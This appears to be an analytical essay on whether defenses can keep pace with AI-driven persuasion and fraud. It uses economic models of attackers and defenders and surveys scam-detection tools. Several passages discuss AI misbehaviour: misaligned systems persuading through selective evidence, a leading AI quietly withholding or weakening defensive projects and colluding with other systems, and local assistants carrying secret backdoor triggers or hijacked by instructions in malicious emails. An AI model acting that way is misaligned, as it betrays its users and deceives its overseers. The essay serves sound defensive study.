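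How many claims the assistant needs to answer depends on why making many claims is persuasive, which the researchers could not determine. If every claim adds a little, the assistant has to answer most of the false ones. If a long list makes it more likely that the listener hears the one argument that appeals to them, the assistant could concentrate on that argument. If people treat the length of the list as a sign of a strong case, it might be enough to remind them that AI can produce a long list for either side.

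Shrinking returns to attack would make the defender's task easier, but would not by themselves shift the balance toward defense, because a defender who never improved would still lose ground, though more slowly. Suppose an unprotected person's opinion moves by 10 points and a defense blocks half of that, so 5 points get through. If the attacker gains 3.19 points by training a model with a hundred times the computing power, the defense has to block 62 percent to keep the effect at 5. Against a persuader that moves opinion by 15.9 points, it would have to block 69 percent. The brief warning about political chatbots blocked about 48 percent, and the flags from a tool that knew the chatbot's plan blocked 78 percent.

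### Whether the tests miss the strongest methods

The results fit the view that returns are flattening, at least for text conversations about policy between strangers. Larger models bring small gains, the best models gain little from the persuasion training tested so far, and readers can take in only a limited amount of information. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, adds that there is no evidence of these strong effects outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the same models. But persuasion in private conversations would be hard to observe, so the lack of evidence is only moderate evidence that AI persuasion is weak outside studies.

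Even if the gains from one method flatten, other methods may work better. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly concerned public policy and people in the US and UK. A persuader who wants someone's savings may use fear or affection instead of statistics. Researchers have good ethical reasons not to test the most harmful tactics at full strength, so the largest effect in published experiments is not an upper bound.

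The most important omission is the relationship between the persuader and the audience. Messages from friends can be unusually effective, and if people came to trust an AI companion similarly, each of its claims could become more persuasive without lengthening the conversation.

A persuader might also control what else a person sees. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay about AI systems with goals their developers did not intend, suggests that such systems could persuade without lying, by highlighting some evidence and ignoring the rest. The essay does not argue for this at length. Fact-checkers would struggle to catch this, because every claim could be true. Selective presentation could also become more effective as people rely on AI for more of their information.

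Reading speed does not limit the effect of threats and payments. An offer of £10,000 takes no longer to read than an offer of £100 and would probably tempt more people, so an attacker could keep gaining influence by spending more, even after better arguments had stopped helping. Checking facts does little against a bribe that the attacker will actually pay. Requiring two officials to approve a decision would help more, because the attacker would have to win over both.

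## Whether defenders will invest enough, and whether they can trust their tools

Someone has to pay for, install and maintain every protection described so far. Garfinkel and Dafoe's models compare attackers and defenders whose investments grow together. In practice, defenders may spend too late, too little or on the wrong tools, and then the balance at equal investment is a poor guide to who gets hurt.

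### How an average can hide exposed defenders

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone divide companies into two groups. "Leading-edge" organizations, such as the largest technology companies, treat security as essential and have the staff to act on new research quickly. "Trailing-edge" organizations run old software, understaff their security teams and install security updates late. Murphy and Stone cite UK government figures suggesting that the trailing edge is large. Only 32 percent of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 percent used two-factor login (a second proof of identity besides a password), and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

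In the software model, average effort can be misleading. In an invented example, 100 companies each run software with 10 flaws, one unit of effort finds one flaw, and the companies use 1,000 units in total. The average of 10 units per company is enough to find every flaw. But if 20 companies use 46 units each and the other 80 use one each, the 20 find all their flaws and the 80 miss nine each.

Higher spending on both sides can make this worse. If attackers match what each of the 80 companies spends, doubling both budgets from one unit to two raises the expected number of usable flaws in each company from 0.9 to 1.6. The 20 leading companies stay safe at twice the budget, but the other 80 are still at budget levels where growth on both sides helps attackers.

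Murphy and Stone think low spending on defense has often been a reasonable gamble. Skilled people used to run most stages of an attack, and there were far more vulnerable companies than people able to attack them, so a company could hope that attacking it wasn't worth anyone's time. AI removes much of this protection because it does the work, helps less skilled people attack, and hides clues that investigators use to identify attackers. A rational criminal won't spend $2,000 in labor on an attack that brings in $500 on average, but if AI cuts the cost to $50, the company becomes a target even though its defenses haven't changed.

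Companies tend to spend more on security after a successful attack. By then, many of them may be competing for the same few experts, and large repairs can take years. An internal audit at the credit agency Equifax found eight deficiencies in how it installed software patches, and the company still had not fixed them when attackers broke in years later, in 2017. When a serious flaw in its web software became public that March, its staff installed the patch within days but missed one old system. Attackers got in through that system in May, and Equifax took 76 days to notice. The attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans, who had no say in how much Equifax spent on security.

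### From companies to people

The argument about costs applies most directly to fraud. A con artist who needs 40 hours to win a pensioner's trust will look for one with large savings, but an AI system can spend the same 40 hours on someone who has $500. Having little to steal has probably protected many people from elaborate fraud, and that protection may soon end. The argument is weaker for political persuasion, because campaigns could already reach nearly everyone through broadcasting.

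Small institutions are the most similar to trailing-edge companies. In a village council or a small charity, the same person may receive and pay the invoices, so there is no colleague to confirm a payment with. The low figure for staff training also matters more for deception than for software, because much of the defense against deception depends on staff.

Individuals are easier to protect than companies in some ways and harder in others. They have no old servers to replace, and a phone maker can send a scam filter to millions of them at once. Murphy and Stone expect trailing-edge companies to benefit similarly when suppliers repair their products, but only after the companies install the repairs. However, a company that survives an attack can spend more on defense the following year, which is no use to a pensioner who has already lost everything.

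Protection is also unequal across languages. *AfrIFact* (2026) tested how well AI models check facts in African languages. Without worked examples, most models were right about 33 percent of the time, and midsize open models did little better than chance. Gemma-3-27B, a larger open model, came close to 60 percent. Supplying the relevant evidence did not reliably help. Further training on a small set of examples improved one promising model, so defenders may be able to close part of the gap with a small investment.

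*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) found similar weaknesses in older models, including GPT-4o. The best models of late 2026 probably do better, but open models of the size tested in *AfrIFact* are closer to what someone could run on their own computer. Weak models also limit attackers in these languages. But a persuader mainly needs fluent text, while a checker also needs reliable sources in the language, so defenders may be worse off.

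### When attackers respond to defense

An attacker who sees a stronger defense may try harder or give up. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model this choice. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the attacker makes y attempts, each at a cost of c, to win a prize worth G. The attacker chooses y to maximize the expected profit:

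G × [1 − (1 − s)^y] − c × y

The attacker makes no attempts at all once the defender has pushed s down to

1 − e^(−c/G)

because even the first bit of effort would then cost more than it could be expected to earn. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, G is 10, c is 1, and z units of defense reduce s from 0.75 to 0.75/(1 + z). Their formulas give these results:

| Units of defense | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attempts the attacker makes | Chance of a break-in |
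|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 1.9 | 93% |
| 2.15 | 24% | 3.7 | 63% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 2.2 | 25% |
| 6.88 | 9.5% | 0 | 0% |

With no defense, the attacker needs few attempts. A moderate defense makes the attacker try more times, and a strong one makes the attack unprofitable. The chance of a break-in falls as the defense gets stronger, so a rising number of attacks does not show that a defense is failing. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of making the attack unprofitable the "price of deterrence."

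The defender may not want to spend that much. Ebel and Mitra find that a defender always does best by going "all in" on deterrence, spending "some" or spending "none," and that the best choice can jump from one to another as the system's initial vulnerability changes. If a unit of defense costs 1, a defender who would lose 10 from a break-in should spend 6.88 on full deterrence, because it would lose an average of 9.3 by doing nothing. A defender who would lose only 5 should spend nothing and accept a 93 percent chance of a break-in.

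This helps explain why trailing-edge companies spend too little on defense. Suppose a break-in does 10 units of damage, half to the company and half to its customers. The company will spend nothing, even though full deterrence would cost less than the total expected damage.

If AI makes attacks cheaper, so that each attempt costs 0.1 instead of 1, the same formulas imply that deterrence takes 74.4 units of defense instead of 6.88. The defender who would lose 10 from a break-in now does best to spend nothing, and a break-in is almost certain. But if AI also makes each unit of defense ten times cheaper, deterrence costs about 7.4 and is worth buying again. In this example, equal savings for both sides barely change the outcome, and the danger is that attackers get the savings before defenders do.

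In the model, attempts succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for repeated messages to the same person. The model better fits a fraudster who contacts many employees of the same company, because any one of them might approve the payment.

### Finding and repairing fast enough to deter an attack

Ebel and Mitra's defender buys one kind of protection. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Subhabrata Majumdar and Rajlakshmi Chavan separate finding a flaw before an attacker does from repairing the damage afterward. A Stackelberg model is one in which one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender commits first, and the model has these variables:

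- m is the rate at which the defender finds and fixes flaws before an attacker uses them.
- μ is the rate of repair after a break-in, so a break-in lasts 1/μ on average.
- a is the attacker's search effort, and r is the rate at which each unit of effort finds flaws.
- v is what the attacker gains per unit of time while a break-in lasts.
- c_A is the cost of each unit of the attacker's effort.

The attacker finds a flaw first with probability ra/(ra + m), so the expected profit is

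(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − c_A × a

The first small amount of effort earns vr/(mμ) per unit and costs c_A per unit. Further effort earns less and less, so the attacker stays out if even the first unit does not pay, which happens when

m × μ ≥ θ, where θ = v × r / c_A

If discovery and repair fall short of this threshold, the attacker breaks in with probability 1 − √(mμ/θ).

For example, suppose v is 4 and r and c_A are both 1, so θ is 4. If m and μ are both 1, the chance of a break-in is 50 percent. Doubling either one reduces it to 29 percent, and doubling both deters the attacker completely. Because the two rates multiply, a defender who finds flaws quickly but repairs them slowly can remain exposed. If AI then cuts the attacker's costs to a quarter, θ rises to 16, and the defender has to double both rates again to deter the attacker.

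Majumdar and Chavan also prove that continued testing will eventually cover every possible attack if the number of attacks is finite, each attack keeps some minimum chance of being discovered, each discovery leads to a working repair, and later changes don't undo that repair. If new attacks keep appearing, the defender can eventually cover each one and still always be exposed to others. A fact-checker who faces an endless supply of false claims is in this position.

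Defenders need much less testing when each repair covers a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in 10 equal families, and each round of testing turns up one attack at random. Repairing all 1,000 takes about 7,500 rounds on average if each repair fixes one attack, but about 29 if each repair fixes a whole family. In persuasion, a family might be a type of scam or a narrative behind many false stories.

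### What it would mean to repair a belief

To apply the model to persuasion, we can treat m as the rate at which defenders catch a deception before it convinces anyone. Repair then means finding the people who believed the deception and correcting them before they act on it, so 1/μ is how long the false belief lasts.

Quick correction works well against a company that sells a useless cure by monthly subscription, because customers cancel sooner and the company earns less from each one. It does little against a fraudster who empties an account within an hour, unless the bank can reverse the payment. A false story about a candidate only has to be believed until election day, because voters can't change their votes afterward.

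Majumdar and Chavan stress that recording a repair does not prove that it worked or that it will last. Both are hard to ensure when correcting beliefs. Some viewers in the deepfake experiments still relied on a video even though they accepted it was fake, and people forget corrections or hear the false claim again. If each month corrections change the minds of 30 percent of believers, while 10 percent of nonbelievers come to believe the claim, the share of believers settles at 25 percent, even if the campaign continues indefinitely.

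A repair should also leave true beliefs intact. For software filters, Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of past attacks and harmless messages. After every update, the defender checks that the filter still blocks all the attacks and none of the harmless messages. A similar test for beliefs would check whether a correction removes the false belief without making people doubt true ones.

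### Whether defensive tools would come from the attacker

Buterin's hope that everyone could have a loyal AI analyzer depends on someone trustworthy building it in time. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay on the forum LessWrong with comments, and several other writers on AI risk joined the discussion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, had not read the essay but questioned the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. Some people develop delusions, or their existing ones worsen, during long conversations with chatbots, which Yudkowsky called AI-induced psychosis. He asked why, if defenders tend to prepare in time, nobody had already built an AI that could talk people out of it. He added that even COVID-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defenses against the next pandemic.

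The absence of one tool is weak evidence about defenses in general, and someone with delusions might refuse to use it. But experiments had already shown that chatbots could weaken belief in conspiracy theories, so a lack of technical ability probably doesn't fully explain why the tool is missing. Yudkowsky's question also fits the record of companies that invest only after an attack.

Kokotajlo raised a more basic problem, which is that nobody in the *AI 2027* ending Buterin criticized could supply a trustworthy analyzer only slightly weaker than the persuader. In that ending, nobody learns how to make an AI system loyal to anyone. The leading American company, OpenBrain, wrongly believes it has succeeded. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has raced just as hard and has the same problem, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyzer anyway. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative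 scenario and predicted that it would be difficult to explain who builds the analyzers before the leading AI can interfere.

The AI researcher Abram Demski pointed out that the best AI systems in the scenario are allied with one another and also develop the defensive technology. If a defense threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Having hundreds of AI companies might not help, since they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Similarity helps the defender in the software model, but Demski worries that similar systems may also share unwanted goals.

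Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that an AI system might be caught if it withheld good defenses. OpenBrain's staff could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be suspicious, and the staff could train the AI not to hold back.

Kokotajlo doubted that this would set off an alarm, because people inside the company would disagree about which projects were best. The AI could therefore fund many impressive ones and neglect those that would stop it. Davidson accepted that OpenBrain was unlikely to make such an effort, and Kokotajlo accepted that the situation would be different if all its staff wanted the defenses and distrusted the AI. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how suspicious the staff would be.

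Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how far behind defenders can be without losing. Kokotajlo feared that trustworthy AI systems six months behind the leader would lose, and would have been more hopeful if several companies were within three months of it. But making a system trustworthy could itself delay a company by more than three months. Davidson thought six months might be fine, because both a takeover and building defenses would take years of physical work.

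Both exchanges were about biological weapons and other physical threats, and Davidson's replies seem weaker for persuasion. A campaign can spread in hours and decide an election within six months, so defenders cannot rely on slow construction to give them time to catch up. Defenders can also distribute a defensive program quickly, but people may be slow to adopt it.

A poor analyzer would be hard to recognize. It could catch nearly every ordinary scam and fail only on arguments that serve the AI that built it, so tests on ordinary scams would not reveal the problem.

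Davidson suggested that one misaligned AI might also protect humans by siding with them and informing on the others. Lukas Finnveden replied that beyond some level of AI capability, people probably could not judge which accusations were true. They would be the audience in a persuasion contest between systems much more capable than they are.

A lead in AI capabilities can also help defenders. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that the companies that spend most on training reach new capabilities first, and that others reach them later as training gets cheaper. The leaders could build defenses in the meantime, although in some fields attack may be so much easier than defense that having better models would not be enough to protect people. This is encouraging for defense against fraudsters who rely on older or weaker models.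 In *AI 2027*, however, the leading system is the attacker, so its lead works against the defenders.

### Who supplies defensive AI in 2026

Phone software now includes some defensive AI. Google's Scam Detection listens to phone calls and warns the user if a conversation resembles a known scam. Google's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, lists it as available on Pixel 6 and later phones in the United States, and on Pixel 9 and later phones in 11 other countries. Google warns that it does not catch every scam and that scammers constantly change their tactics. Android Authority (2026) reported in February that the feature, previously limited to Pixels, was coming to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones.

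Users have to turn on scam detection for phone calls. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that this gives them control, because calls are more fleeting than stored messages. The audio stays on the phone, and the feature never runs during calls with the user's contacts. These choices protect privacy, but they leave out people who never open the settings or who are deceived by someone in their contacts.

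A separate version for text messages is more widely available. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* announced that it had expanded to more than 20 countries, with support for languages including English, Arabic, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. A more capable version runs only on the latest flagship phones in the US, Canada and the UK. Someone with a cheap phone who speaks a less common language therefore gets less protection, or none. Google's announcements list phones and countries but not numbers of users, so they don't show how many people use the tools.

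These tools look for scams and do not check whether a chatbot is steering its user toward a sponsored product or a political view. A company that sells advertising or AI assistants also has less reason to warn its customers about persuasion that earns it money.

The alternative is an assistant that the user controls. *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026* (Buterin, 2026) describes running an open AI model on a laptop with a powerful graphics card. The model summarized and translated well. When Buterin tested it with a scam email, it refused to send the email the first time and gave a warning the second time. But it made simple mistakes and failed at difficult programming, and Buterin concluded that local AI was "far from powerful enough" for many important tasks. Few people own such a laptop or would set up the software themselves, and Buterin warned readers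 against copying the setup and assuming it was secure.

A defensive AI can be untrustworthy even if it runs on the user's own computer. Its developer could have trained it to serve the developer's interests when it encounters a secret trigger, and users usually cannot see how a model they download was trained. A malicious email or website can also contain instructions that make the AI act against its user. The AI therefore gives attackers another target, which is especially valuable if it can read messages and send money.

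Buterin proposes requiring two approvals for risky actions, one from the person and one from the AI. People get distracted and don't study databases of scams, while AI models have different weaknesses, so he hopes few deceptions will fool both. For example, if a person falls for 20 percent of scams, the AI misses 10 percent, and their mistakes are independent, then 2 percent of scams succeed.

This protection depends on people continuing to think for themselves. If they come to trust the assistant so much that they fall for 60 percent of the scams it approves, 6 percent of scams succeed, which is still fewer than the 20 percent that succeed with no assistant. But if the assistant's maker is deceiving them and the assistant approves all of the maker's scams, 60 percent succeed, three times as many as with no assistant.

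Buterin would like many groups to maintain open scam detectors based on different values, so that users have a real choice.
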